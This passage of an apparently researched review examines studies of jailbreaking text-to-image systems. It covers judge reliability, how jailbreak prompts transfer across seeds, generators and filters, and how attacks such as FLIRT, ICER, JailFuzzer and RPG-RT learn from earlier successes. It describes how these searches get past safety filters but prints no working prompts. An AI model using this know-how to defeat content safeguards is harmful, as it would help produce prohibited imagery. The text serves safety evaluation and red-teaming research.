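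| Judge | DALL·E 3 | Leonardo.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% / 70% | 87% / 76% |
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 88% / 55% |
| Q16 | 27% / 57% | 58% / 87% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 70% / 83% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 70% / 95% |

People confirmed 53 of the 189 images in the DALL·E 3 set as violations. NudeNet detected 8% of those, or about four. On Leonardo.ai, a much more permissive service, it detected over half, probably because DALL·E 3's own filter had already removed the images that a simple detector would recognise. If so, a detector's performance on an unfiltered model is a poor guide to its reliability on a filtered one, where it will tend to miss more violations.

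Gemini did better, but a third of the DALL·E 3 images it flagged weren't violations by the human standard. Its recall is probably overstated because violations with low Gemini scores are underrepresented in the labelled sample. The team chose images for labelling partly by their Gemini scores and took extra ones from the high-scoring group.

The results also depend on the threshold and on which model judges the images. On a set of 582 sexual-content images, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 70% to 95% but cut recall from 84% to 39%. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found only 30% of violations at the 0.7 threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each left more than 200 of the images unrated, mostly because they refused or returned errors.

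Human labels have limits of their own. The reviewers belonged to the research team, and they worked with minimal guidance and no detailed examples. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was moderate for nudity, at 0.46 to 0.57. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On DALL·E 3 images it was lower for self-injury (0.38), graphic violence (0.37), suicide (0.34) and hate (0.24). Whether an image counts as violent may depend on what a liquid is supposed to be, or on objects in the background that suggest an innocent explanation. Gemini's precision in these categories was only about 50%, but with labels this uncertain, some of its apparent errors may be cases on which people would disagree anyway.

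For most results outside nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated the success rate instead of reviewing every flagged image. They multiplied the rate based on Gemini's labels by Gemini's precision, which is the share of flagged images in a labelled sample that were real violations. If Gemini counts 50% of prompts as successful and its precision is 40%, the adjusted rate is 20%. This correction is rough because precision applies to single images, while a prompt succeeds if any of its three images qualifies, so a prompt with several flagged images is more than 40% likely to include a real violation. The correction also doesn't account for violations that Gemini missed.

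### How a search learns to satisfy its judge

A judge's errors do more damage when a search uses its verdicts as a reward. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 attempts produce a real violation, and that the judge flags 8% of violations and 1% of harmless images. It will flag 8 of the 100 violations and 99 of the 9,900 harmless images, so about 93% of the apparent successes are false. If the search then produces more prompts like the ones that led to flagged images, it will mostly get better at making harmless images that the judge wrongly flags.

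Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for this effect in three earlier methods that train a language model to write attack prompts. They ran each method with its original reward, then rescored its outputs with Gemini. The first two methods targeted an open model with a lenient filter, and the third targeted DALL·E 3.

| Method | Success by its own judge | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 100% | 0% |
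| FGPI (reimplemented) | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images in 990 target calls (0.3%) |

The two percentages in the last row have different denominators. The three images came from at most three of the 33 starting prompts, so the comparable drop is from 52% to no more than 9%. That is still a large drop, but much smaller than 52% to 0.3% suggests. The true final figure could be somewhat higher because Gemini missed some violations. The FGPI row uses the same 75 prompts throughout and is the cleanest evidence of the three, although the team had to rebuild that method from its published description.

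Training the same methods with Gemini as the reward raised the share of images that Gemini classified as violations from 0% to 13.0% for the curiosity-driven method, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. Because Gemini supplied both the reward and the final score, some of the gain may come from fitting Gemini's scoring.

A better judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kharlapenko and colleagues found during pilot runs that their search exploited gaps in the written criteria, and they revised the criteria before finalizing them for the main tests. In the main search on DALL·E 3, people confirmed only 44% of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes, although its precision on the labelled images had been 67%. On the other three services, the confirmed share was close to the precision measured beforehand. Human review of the final candidates is therefore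 hard to replace, even when the judge has done well on labelled images.

The same concern applies to Chin and colleagues' method, which uses NudeNet both to guide the search for nudity and to determine success. They checked its classifier against the opinions of 31 people and found a false positive rate of 5.9% at the cut-off for success, 0.8. They set a looser cut-off of 0.6 for adding examples to the experience replay store, because including borderline images improved overall performance. The false positive rate at that cut-off was 19.6%. But they also measured the improvement with NudeNet, so some of it could reflect higher NudeNet scores rather than more actual nudity.

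## Experiments on reusing and transferring a successful prompt

Reuse and transfer are simpler to measure than learning, because the prompt stays the same and only the system or the random seed changes.

### Sending the same prompt again

In the 2023 SneakyPrompt experiments, Yang and colleagues searched for jailbreaks against Stable Diffusion with one filter at a time, then resent the prompts that had passed. Prompts found against the two text-based filters passed every time, while those found against filters that check the image passed 69% to 72% of the time. In a harmless version of the experiment, where the filter blocked pictures of cats and dogs, the rate was 59%.

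The random seed explains the difference. A text-based filter gives the same prompt the same result until the provider changes the filter, so a 100% reuse rate is guaranteed and doesn't show how weak the filter is. A filter that checks the image examines a different picture for each new seed, and some of those pictures are easier to recognise as prohibited.

Nearly all the prompts passed the image-checking filters on first use, but a search stops as soon as one image passes, so it may settle on a prompt that would pass only one time in ten. Sending the prompt again tests how reliably it passes. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, SneakyPrompt and an older text-altering method called TextBugger both found a passing prompt for every request. On reuse, SneakyPrompt's prompts passed 69% of the time and TextBugger's only 39%. Yang and colleagues think TextBugger changes the text too little for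 its prompts to keep passing with a new seed.

The later version of their paper repeats all of SneakyPrompt's reuse rates and adds a run with an extra filter that rejects non-English words. In that run, the reuse rates were 56% to 67% for the image-checking filters and still 100% for the text-based ones. The reuse rate for some hand-written prompts from earlier research, used as a comparison, changed from 23.51% in the first version to 33.30% in the later one. In the first version, 33.30% was the rate for those prompts on first use.

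On DALL·E 2, the search succeeded only 57% of the time, but the prompts it found passed the filter every time Yang and colleagues reused them. A filter that mainly checked the prompt's text would produce this result, but the researchers couldn't see how DALL·E 2's filter worked.

Prompts from other attacks also often passed the filters again when reused. In *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024), stored prompts always passed the text-based filters again but passed a text-image filter only about half the time. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023) tried each stored prompt ten times, and every prompt passed at least six times.

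All these rates count only passes, but *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), which introduced the P4D attack, counted unsafe images. It tested four versions of Stable Diffusion that suppress unsafe content during generation, and reran each successful prompt with ten new seeds. Nearly all ten seeds produced unsafe images on two versions, and more than seven did on the other two. Some attacks are less stable. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows prompts that produce nudity with some seeds but not with others.

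### How extra tries raise the success rate

If a prompt passes with probability p and the tries are independent, its chance of passing at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Stable Diffusion's own filter, the chance p that a single image passes was about 0.69, so the chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.31³ ≈ 0.97. With the same prompts and filter, a study that counts a prompt as successful if any of three images passes would therefore report about 97%, while a study that generates one image per prompt would report about 69%.

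The 97% is an upper limit because 69% is an average over many prompts, and the 97% would hold only if every prompt had the same 69% chance of passing on each try. If 69% of the prompts always passed and the rest almost never did, the average would still be about 69%, but three tries would barely raise it. Real prompts fall somewhere between these extremes.

*MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for one try and for five, so we can check how far real prompts depart from the formula. The attack replaces the sensitive words in a prompt with invented ones, using a detector's score for the resulting image to guide the search for replacements. The table shows the results for sexual content on ordinary Stable Diffusion and on three versions with built-in protection. The last column applies the formula to the one-try rate.

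| Model | One try | Five tries | Five tries, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 56% | 96% | 98% |
| SafeGen | 38% | 76% | 91% |
| ESD | 62% | 74% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 24% | 34% | 75% |

The formula works well for the unprotected model but badly for PromptGuard, where some prompts apparently succeed often and most never do, so retrying a failed prompt rarely helps. Because the formula can fail like this, researchers need the results of individual tries to reliably convert a three-try success rate into a one-try rate, or to compare studies that allow different numbers of tries.

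Extra tries against a text-based filter help only if the tester changes the prompt between them. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the bypass rate against one text-based filter rose from 71% to 98% as more trials were allowed for finding a prompt.

### Moving a prompt to another generator

A transfer experiment can change the generator, the filter or the request. Changing only one of them shows how much the prompt's success depended on that one.

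Zhang and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks found on one image generator also work on others. They took 100 requests in each of four categories and searched for jailbreaks against Stable Diffusion 1.4, protected by a text classifier and an image filter. They then sent the same prompts to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX behind the same filters. Each cell below gives the share of prompts that passed the filters, followed by the share that passed and produced an image that a vision-language model marked as prohibited.

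| Content | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 99% / 75% | 80% / 50% | 81% / 43% |
| Violent | 97% / 93% | 96% / 92% | 97% / 89% |
| Disturbing | 86% / 82% | 81% / 81% | 81% / 76% |
| Illegal | 95% / 72% | 96% / 68% | 96% / 70% |

The prompts worked almost as well on the new generators, except for sexual content. For that category, success was 43% on FLUX by this measure and 47% on Stable Diffusion 3 by a specialised detector, although Zhang and colleagues write that it stayed above 50% throughout.

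The text classifier's result depends only on the prompt, so it was the same for all three generators. The drop in the share of sexual prompts that passed, from 99% to about 80%, must therefore come from the image filter. Ordinary reuse losses might account for much of this drop, because a new generator also means a new random draw, and Yang and colleagues' prompts lost about 30 percentage points from a new draw alone. The comparison did not include a control that reran the same prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with new seeds, so it can't separate these losses from a failure to transfer.

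Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with the OptJail attack. They optimised 200 mainly sexual prompts once, on FLUX, and then used them to generate images with SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The share of images that passed each of three image filters fell by only five or six percentage points, from 75.5% to 69.4% in the case of InternVL2.

The images also matched the original requests less closely. Their average CLIP score fell from 0.276 to 0.258, below the 0.26 minimum that the search had required on FLUX. When four people rated 200 images for Chen and colleagues, they judged most of those scoring above 0.26 fully aligned with the request, and most of those between 0.23 and 0.26 only partly aligned. Some of the apparent transfer to SDXL may therefore consist of images that passed because they showed less of what was requested.

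Ye and colleagues tested whether successful prompts transfer from ordinary Stable Diffusion to versions with concept erasure, using everyday objects as stand-ins for prohibited content. The table gives the success rate for one try, then for five.

| Object | Stable Diffusion | ESD | FMN | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 96% / 100% | 64% / 88% | 78% / 98% | 46% / 88% |
| Cat | 86% / 98% | 32% / 74% | 74% / 98% | 44% / 80% |
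| Bird | 70% / 94% | 44% / 78% | 64% / 84% | 58% / 80% |
| Car | 92% / 100% | 50% / 94% | 86% / 98% | 60% / 96% |

How well the dog prompts transfer to EAP depends on the number of tries. With five tries, they do almost as well on EAP as on ordinary Stable Diffusion (88% against 100%). With one try, their success rate falls by more than half, from 96% on ordinary Stable Diffusion to 46% on EAP. The prompts do transfer, but the five-try figures don't show most of the protection that erasure provides.

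This kind of transfer is also easy because the erased models are altered copies of Stable Diffusion and keep most of what it learned. Success on them is much weaker evidence that a prompt will work on a generator that another company trained from scratch.

### Moving a prompt to another filter

Chen and colleagues optimised their 200 prompts against ShieldLM, and 99.0% passed. In their main transfer test, they submitted the prompts unchanged to five other text filters. The pass rate was 99.0% for a keyword list, 97.5% for Detoxify (a classifier for toxic comments), 97.0% for GPT-4.1, 83.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31.0% for a small classifier trained on Reddit posts.

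They also optimised prompts against each of the three filters built on language models, then tested those prompts on the other two. Each row shows how often one filter passed the prompts optimised against each of the three.

| Filter tested | Search on ShieldLM | Search on GPT-4.1 | Search on DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM | 99.0% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

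Within each row, where the tested filter is the same, the pass rate is 0.5 to 7.5 points lower for prompts transferred from another filter than for prompts found by searching against the tested one. Using all three filters together would also give a provider only limited protection against the prompts found by searching against ShieldLM. At least 79.5% of these prompts would pass all three filters, even if no two filters blocked the same prompt.

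A high transfer rate could simply mean that the tested filter lets most rewritten prompts through. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, ShieldLM passed only 29.5% of prompts that a language model had rewritten once without feedback, and 47.0% after repeated rewriting without feedback. It passed more than 90% of prompts optimised against GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, so optimising against another filter clearly helped. Part of the gain may have come from milder wording, since the CLIP score used to check the meaning is a poor test of whether the prohibited element survived.

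In a separate comparison with older attacks, Chen and colleagues also report pass rates for OptJail prompts optimised against each filter individually. For all five of the other text filters, these rates are identical to the transfer rates, to the last decimal, and the paper doesn't explain why. They also conflict with the table above, where individually optimised prompts pass DeepSeek-V3 87.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% here. One set of results may be mislabelled. The table is the better guide to how much transfer lowers the pass rate, because it gives separate results for the two conditions.

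The 31.0% on the Reddit classifier is the one clear failure. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the filter blocking too much, since it also rejected 68.9% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions. But when Jin and colleagues tested what seems to be the same classifier on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, it blocked only 14.6%. The classifier may be especially sensitive to the indirect style that OptJail produces. If so, it is a real obstacle to those prompts and would burden ordinary users less than Chen and colleagues suggest.

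Ye and colleagues tested their prompts on three text filters. According to the paper, the search ran only against Stable Diffusion's safety filter, but the score it maximises depends on the image detector and doesn't include any filter's output. For sexual content, 100% of the prompts passed a keyword list, 82% passed Latent Guard (a filter that looks for prohibited concepts in the prompt's embedding) and 70% passed the Reddit classifier. For violence, the rates were 100%, 80% and 98%, respectively. These figures count every prompt that passed, whatever the image showed. The same search therefore produces prompts that pass several filters, but the results don't show that passing one filter makes a prompt more likely to pass another.

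Other evidence suggests that a prompt that passes one filter often fails to pass another. Chen and colleagues tested prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an older attack that writes its prompts without querying the filter. Of these prompts, 85.0% passed the keyword list but only 5.5% passed Detoxify, so at most about one in fifteen of those that passed the keyword list also passed Detoxify.

JailbreakDiffBench, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, compares filters more broadly, but it doesn't start from prompts known to have passed one of them. On the same 5,750 prohibited or jailbreak prompts, a keyword filter caught 16%, the classifier that Chen and colleagues found so strict caught 83%, and GPT-4o caught 91%, though it also blocked 55% of harmless prompts. Most prompts that get past the keyword filter would therefore fail against GPT-4o. It isn't surprising when a prompt that passes a strict filter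 also passes a lenient one. The high transfer rates between ShieldLM, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are more informative because all three were hard for several older attacks to get past.

Chen and colleagues also sent their prompts to DALL·E 3, where 84.0% passed. This changed the generator and every filter at once, so we can't tell from the result which of them the prompts exploited. The 84.0% also measures how many prompts passed, with similarity scores used to check the images, and older methods have done much worse on DALL·E 3 when people reviewed the results.

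### Moving a prompt to another kind of request

A complete prompt usually can't transfer to a different request because it describes a particular picture, so a tester can reuse only part of it or the method that produced it. None of these experiments adapts a prompt found for one category of request, such as violence, to another, such as sexual content, while holding everything else fixed. Zhang and colleagues cover four categories, but they search for a prompt separately for each request.

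The closest test is a control by Chen and colleagues, who added the same harmless visual cue to images for all 200 requests and measured how many passed. For InternVL2, 46.0% passed, compared with 56.0% when a learned policy chose a cue for each image. The comparison includes no rate for the same images without any cue, so it is unclear whether the fixed cue helped at all.

The choice of requests can greatly change an attack's results, even with the same filter. Chen and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both tested PGJ, the attack that rewrites requests with a language model, on the Reddit classifier. Its prompts passed 10% of the time in the first study and 54% in the second, which used only sexual requests for that figure. Both sets of requests are called NSFW-200, but one comes from SneakyPrompt and the other is a new set modelled on I2P. Differences in how the two teams ran PGJ may also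 have contributed. Still, the fivefold difference is larger than most of the transfer losses above, and it means that a success rate on one set of requests is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

### Do the systems share a weakness?

One suggested reason why prompts transfer is that many generators use similar text encoders, so a prompt that preserves a prohibited meaning for one will preserve it for others. Yang and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing the text encoder their search uses to measure how close an image is to the request. With Stable Diffusion as the target, they compared an encoder identical to the target's with a different one. The reuse rates were 68.87% and 69.35%, respectively, and both searches needed about ten calls to the target. The matching encoder produced images slightly closer to the original requests but made little difference to passing the filter,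 so a tester doesn't need a copy of the target's encoder. Because both searches targeted Stable Diffusion, the experiment can't establish whether prompts transfer better between generators that share an encoder.

Chen and colleagues suggest that images from SDXL matched the requests less well because the team had optimised the prompts for FLUX's encoder. Zhang and colleagues attribute their losses to differences in how well generators infer an implied meaning. Neither team tested its explanation. A test would need several generators that differ only in encoder or in this ability, and controls for the effect of a new seed.

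Similar training data is another plausible cause, but there is even less evidence for it. None of these experiments varied the training data while keeping the rest of the system fixed. Ye and colleagues' erased models share both training data and architecture with the original model, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

There is better evidence that text filters share a weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave 100 of their sexual jailbreak prompts to four language models and asked how likely each prompt was to be sexual. All four models gave probabilities near 1 for openly sexual prompts and near 0 for safe ones, but mostly intermediate values for the jailbreaks. This shared uncertainty would help explain why jailbreak prompts transfer so easily between filters built on language models.

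The uncertainty may also be justified. If a prompt produces nudity with some seeds and not with others, its text doesn't determine whether the image will break the rules. A text filter trained to block such prompts would also block some requests that would have produced harmless images, whereas a check on the finished image can treat the two outcomes differently. Part of the shared weakness would then be the reliance on text alone, which a provider could address without identifying every prompt that exploits it.

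Testing whether a prompt transfers can't establish how many weaknesses there are. Two filters may accept the same prompt for different reasons, such as a word missing from a keyword list and a badly placed threshold in a classifier, and each would then need its own repair. A prompt may also fail to transfer even though both systems have the same fault, because the second filter happens to catch it. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to repair the suspected fault in the same way in both systems and check whether the same prompts stop working in both.

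## Experiments on learning from earlier successes

Since 2023, several groups have built attacks that learn from past successes, but few have compared them with an otherwise identical search that does not use those successes.

### Successful prompts as examples

A language model can imitate examples in its input without retraining, which is called in-context learning. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used this ability to attack Stable Diffusion. Each search began with a few seed prompts, which a small language model imitated to write a new one. Two detectors, NudeNet and Q16, then checked the resulting image. If either flagged it, the new prompt could replace one of the examples, and the next attempt used the updated list. Each search made 1,000 attempts.

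The researchers tried four rules for replacing examples. A queue drops the oldest example, so the human-written seeds eventually disappear and the search may drift. A stack replaces only its latest addition and keeps the rest. A scoring rule makes whichever single replacement most improves the list, or none:

X(t+1) = arg max over X of λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + …

Here X is a candidate list, each O is an objective (such as the detectors' scores or the variety of the examples), and each λ is the weight of an objective. The fourth rule combines the stack with scoring.

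Using the scoring rule, FLIRT produced a flagged image in 85% of attempts on ordinary Stable Diffusion, compared with 34% for an older method called stochastic few-shot. On the version with the strongest steering away from unsafe content, the figures were 41% and 14%. But the older method also learns from successes. It writes 1,000 prompts, picks examples from that batch with a preference for high detector scores, and then writes 1,000 more. The experiment therefore compares continuous feedback with a single round of it. FLIRT also started with human-written seed prompts, while the older method apparently wrote its first batch without examples.

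The success rates also include many repeats. The table shows the results on a mildly steered version of Stable Diffusion with its own safety filter switched on. The last column follows from the other two because repeats can account for only a limited number of the flagged attempts.

| Rule | Flagged attempts per 1,000 | Different prompts per 1,000 | Different prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 809 | 58 | at most 58 |
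| Scoring | 796 | 195 | at most 195 |
| Stack | 482 | 973 | 455 to 482 |
| Stack with scoring | 461 | 994 | 455 to 461 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 295 | 959 | 254 to 295 |

The queue had the highest success rate but produced the fewest different jailbreaks. It mostly found a few prompts that worked and kept sending them, which is closer to reuse than to learning. Mehrabi and colleagues noticed the same tendency in the scoring rule. Adding variety as a second objective reduced the repetition but also lowered the success rate somewhat.

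The stack found more distinct jailbreaks than stochastic few-shot. But it keeps all but one of its original examples for the whole run, so its advantage may come more from good starting examples than from what it learned during the run.

One of the paper's robustness checks nearly provided the missing control. The researchers flipped a random share of the detectors' verdicts to see how much detector errors mattered. On ordinary Stable Diffusion, the scoring rule succeeded 89% of the time with 5% of verdicts flipped and 78% with 20% flipped. Flipping half would have made the verdicts uninformative, and the remaining success rate would have shown how well the seeds and the language model worked without feedback.

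Amazon, where the FLIRT researchers worked, later adapted the method to test its own models. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), human evaluators identify the seeds, and the successful prompts from each round are used in the next. Amazon says the method makes red-teaming easier to scale and repeat, which is useful to a developer even if a fresh search would have found the same weaknesses.

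### An archive and a rule for choosing from it

Chin and colleagues replaced FLIRT's short list with an archive that keeps growing. Their method, ICER, stores pairs, each consisting of an original request and a rewritten version of it. The archive begins with three ordinary caption-writing examples from a public tool. For each new request, the method then works as follows:

1. A selection rule picks three pairs from the archive.
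2. A language model sees them alongside the new request and writes a new prompt.
3. The protected image model draws both the request and the new prompt, and the method checks that the two images are similar enough.
4. If they are, a detector scores the new image for prohibited content.
5. The three pairs gain or lose credit, and the new prompt joins the archive if its score is high enough.

ICER needs to favor pairs with good records to avoid wasting attempts on bad ones, while still testing pairs that have hardly been tried and may be better. This is a bandit problem, and ICER uses a standard solution called Thompson sampling. Each pair has its own Beta distribution, with parameters α and β, representing uncertainty about how useful the pair is. Before every attempt, ICER draws a random number from each distribution and picks the three pairs with the highest draws. A new pair starts at α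 = β = 1, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so it has a fair chance of being picked. As its record grows, its draws cluster around α/(α + β).

After an attempt, all three pairs receive the same update:

- after a jailbreak, α rises by 1;
- after a similar image that isn't a jailbreak, α rises by the detector's score s, and β by 1 − s;
- after an image that fails the similarity check, β rises by 1 minus the similarity.

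Suppose a new pair first contributes to a jailbreak. Its parameters become (2, 1), with an average of 0.67. It then contributes to a near miss that the detector scores at 0.4, which changes the parameters to (2.4, 1.6) and lowers the average to 0.60. A third attempt produces an image with a similarity of only 0.5, which changes them to (2.4, 2.1) and lowers the average to 0.53. The method therefore updates the parameters after nearly every attempt, including failures.

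### With and without the archive

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from an experiment in which Chin and colleagues switched off the archive. Both versions used the same instructions, three starting examples and budget of one pass through the requests. One version added new pairs and chose among them by Thompson sampling, while the other kept showing the original three examples. The researchers repeated the test for violence, and for nudity with an alternative rewriting strategy. Each cell gives the share of requests jailbroken without the archive, the share with it, and the ratio.

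| Test | ESD | SLD-MAX | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 15.24% → 24.25% (1.59) | 34.76% → 38.41% (1.10) | 13.09% → 19.53% (1.49) | 3.86% → 7.08% (1.83) |
| Violence | 18.52% → 34.26% (1.85) | 22.22% → 29.63% (1.33) | 13.89% → 24.07% (1.73) | 6.94% → 12.04% (1.73) |
| Nudity, alternative strategy | 18.67% → 24.68% (1.32) | 39.91% → 48.28% (1.21) | 13.09% → 18.69% (1.43) | 4.51% → 6.45% (1.43) |

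The archive helped in all twelve comparisons, typically increasing the number of successful jailbreaks by a third to four fifths. Some gains are small in absolute terms. In the first row, the number of jailbroken requests out of 466 rose from 18 to 33 on AdvUnlearn and from 162 to 179 on SLD-MAX. The SLD-MAX gain could easily be chance in a single run, but chance is a poor explanation for the whole table because the archive helped consistently across models, content and strategies.

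The timing of the successes also suggests learning. For nudity, the version without the archive led for about the first 140 requests, then the archive version overtook it and stayed ahead. An advantage present from the start, such as a luckier set of prompts, wouldn't produce that pattern. For violence, the archive version led throughout and its lead in total successes grew, but that would also happen if its advantage on each request stayed constant.

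In another comparison in the same paper, ICER did much better with an archive than with fixed examples, but much of the difference probably comes from extra attempts. ICER jailbroke 48.71% of nudity requests on ESD with the archive and Thompson sampling, 43.35% with the archive and random selection, and 15.24% with fixed examples. All eight fixed-example results are identical to those from the one-pass experiment, while the archive versions ran for 2,000 iterations on nudity and 1,000 on violence. During the longer runs, ICER retried requests that it had failed to jailbreak, visiting some as many as six times.

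Visiting each request more times raises the success rate even if the method learns nothing. If fixed examples jailbroke 15.24% of the remaining requests on every visit, six visits would reach 1 − 0.8476⁶ ≈ 63%, more than ICER achieved with its archive. In practice they would reach less, because the remaining requests are the harder ones. The same formula gives 81% for the archive version, which actually reached 49%. Without a long run on fixed examples, there is no way to tell how much of the rise from 15% to 43% came from the archive and how much from trying again.

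### What the control leaves open

The one-pass experiment shows that the archive helps, but not that it helps because it contains successes. The control used the same three ordinary captions throughout, while the archive's examples varied from one attempt to the next and were closer in subject to the new requests because they came from the same collection. Earlier rewrites of prohibited requests may also make a language model less likely to refuse to write another.

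An archive of failed rewrites would have been a better control. It would be just as varied and close in subject, but would contain no information about what gets through the filter. Chin and colleagues tested neither this nor an equally varied set of harmless prompts.

The comparison between random selection and Thompson sampling helps a little here, because both methods had growing archives and the same number of iterations. Thompson sampling did better in all eight tests, by 2 to 8 percentage points. It concentrates on pairs with good records, so it probably gives the language model less varied examples than random selection does. If only variety mattered, random selection should have done at least as well. The choice of examples apparently matters, and the record of earlier attempts helps identify good ones.

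It is unclear what successful jailbreaks have in common. If they clustered tightly, successful new prompts should resemble the stored prompts that inspired them more than unsuccessful ones do. Chin and colleagues measured this resemblance with text embeddings. On ESD, the average similarity was 0.504 for successful prompts and 0.490 for unsuccessful ones. Successful prompts were also more similar on Receler and AdvUnlearn, but slightly less similar on SLD-MAX. Chin and colleagues concluded that similarity can't explain why ICER works. But this is weak evidence against the kind of clustering that would matter to a provider, because text embeddings mostly capture subject matter, and prompts about different subjects can exploit the same weakness.

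### Remembering failures as well

*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* presents JailFuzzer, an attack that uses its memory of earlier attempts in two ways. One AI model, the writer, retrieves the successes most similar to the current request, summarises why they might have worked, and uses that summary to revise the prompt. Another, the selector, uses both successes and failures to predict which of several candidates would pass the filter. JailFuzzer sends only the best candidate to the target, which reduces the number of target calls.

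The researchers tested different amounts of memory against Stable Diffusion's own filter. An attempt counted as a success if the image passed the filter and had a CLIP score of at least 0.26 when compared with the original request.

| Successes shown to writer | Successes and failures shown to selector | Success rate | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81.65% | 12.11 |
| 5 | 10 of each | 100% | 7.04 |
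| 10 | 10 of each | 100% | 8.31 |
| 10 | 20 of each | 100% | 7.95 |
| 20 | 10 of each | 50.46% | 9.85 |
| 20 | 20 of each | 52.29% | 9.64 |

A moderate memory raised the success rate and cut the number of target calls by about 40%, but too much memory was worse than none. The researchers attribute this to the language models, which lose track of the task when the input gets too long. Chin and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, where three examples worked better than four or five. So past successes help only if the prompt writer can make sense of them, and a more capable model might benefit from far more of them than these models did.

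This experiment removes the successes, the failures and the writer's summarising step together, so it can't show how much the successes contributed. The attack also still worked on more than four fifths of the requests without memory, which suggests that memory mainly shortens the search against a filter this weak.

The attack's progress over time is more informative. JailFuzzer works in loops, and each later loop retries the requests that have failed so far, starting from their original wording. The first loop allows four calls to the target model per request, and the later ones allow ten. The cumulative success rate after successive loops was 33.07%, 62.20%, 96.85%, 97.64% and 100%. These percentages fit a set of 127 requests, in which case the second loop solved 37 of the remaining 85 (44%) and the third solved 44 of the remaining 48 (92%).

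The success rate did not fall from the second loop to the third, which is hard to explain without learning. Both loops had the same budget, but the third used requests on which the method had failed in both earlier loops, so its success rate should have fallen if it had learned nothing. Memory is also the only part of the method that carries over from one loop to the next.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning to write milder prompts. The average CLIP score fell slightly after the first loop, from 0.281 to 0.274, and a CLIP score doesn't show whether the prohibited element is still in the picture.

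Enlarging the pool of requests, which gives the method more successes to learn from, helped only slightly. The success rate was 98% with a pool of 50 requests and 100% with 100 or 200, and the average number of target calls fell from 7.86 to 7.06 and then to 7.04. The method seems to have learned most of what it could about this filter from fewer than 100 requests, which would make sense if the successes exploited a small number of weaknesses.

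### Putting the experience into the model's weights

ICER and JailFuzzer give their language models notes without retraining them. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead retrained the language model, which stores the experience in its weights. Their method, RPG-RT, has the model write 30 versions of each request and sends them all to the target. It then pairs versions that did better with versions that did worse, and trains the model to favour the better ones. The process runs for ten rounds.

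The rules for deciding which version did better are simple. A version that produces a prohibited image beats one that produces a harmless image or a refusal. Between two prohibited images, or two harmless ones, the higher score wins:

score = harm + c × similarity

Harm estimates how strongly the image shows prohibited content, similarity compares the rest of the image with what the original request would have produced, and c sets the balance between them. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, 78% of the images counted as successes with c = 1, 43% with c = 2 (the researchers' choice) and 23% with c = 3. As with ICER, requiring a closer match to the original request sharply lowered the success rate.

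Because the model's experience is stored in its weights, the researchers could test it on new requests without sending the target more practice prompts. They trained the model on 95 nudity requests and tested it on 94 others. The figures are shares of images, with 30 images per request.

| Target | Training requests | New requests | Best older attack on the new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion with its own filter | 43.16% | 37.94% | 15.57% |
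| SLD-strong (steered) | 76.95% | 69.50% | 69.15% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 97.26% | 96.77% | 57.27% |

The model did nearly as well on the new requests as on the old ones, so it hadn't just memorised good rewrites. The older attacks in the last column had the advantage of a new search for each new request. Blocking every prompt from the training run would not remove the model's ability.

But Cao and colleagues don't report how the language model performed before training. It might already have succeeded some of the time when asked to rewrite the same requests, perhaps often on an easy target like Stable Diffusion 3. In their ablations, they remove parts of the scoring model and vary c, but they never remove the feedback. The new requests also came from the same collection as the old ones and concerned the same kind of content, so the test provides little evidence about whether learning to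 obtain nudity helps in obtaining violent images.

Training also takes many calls to the target model. In the paper's comparison, RPG-RT needed 9,000 calls before it could handle new requests without further calls. SneakyPrompt needed 50 per request, so 9,000 calls would have been enough for 180 separate searches. For a tester with a few dozen requests, starting from scratch each time takes fewer calls, though it is probably less successful.

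Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, went further and dropped the individual requests altogether. They trained a language model so that the prompts it writes, taken as a whole, are likely to produce prohibited images and unlikely to resemble each other. In symbols, training minimises the average of

E(x) + (1/β) log p(x)

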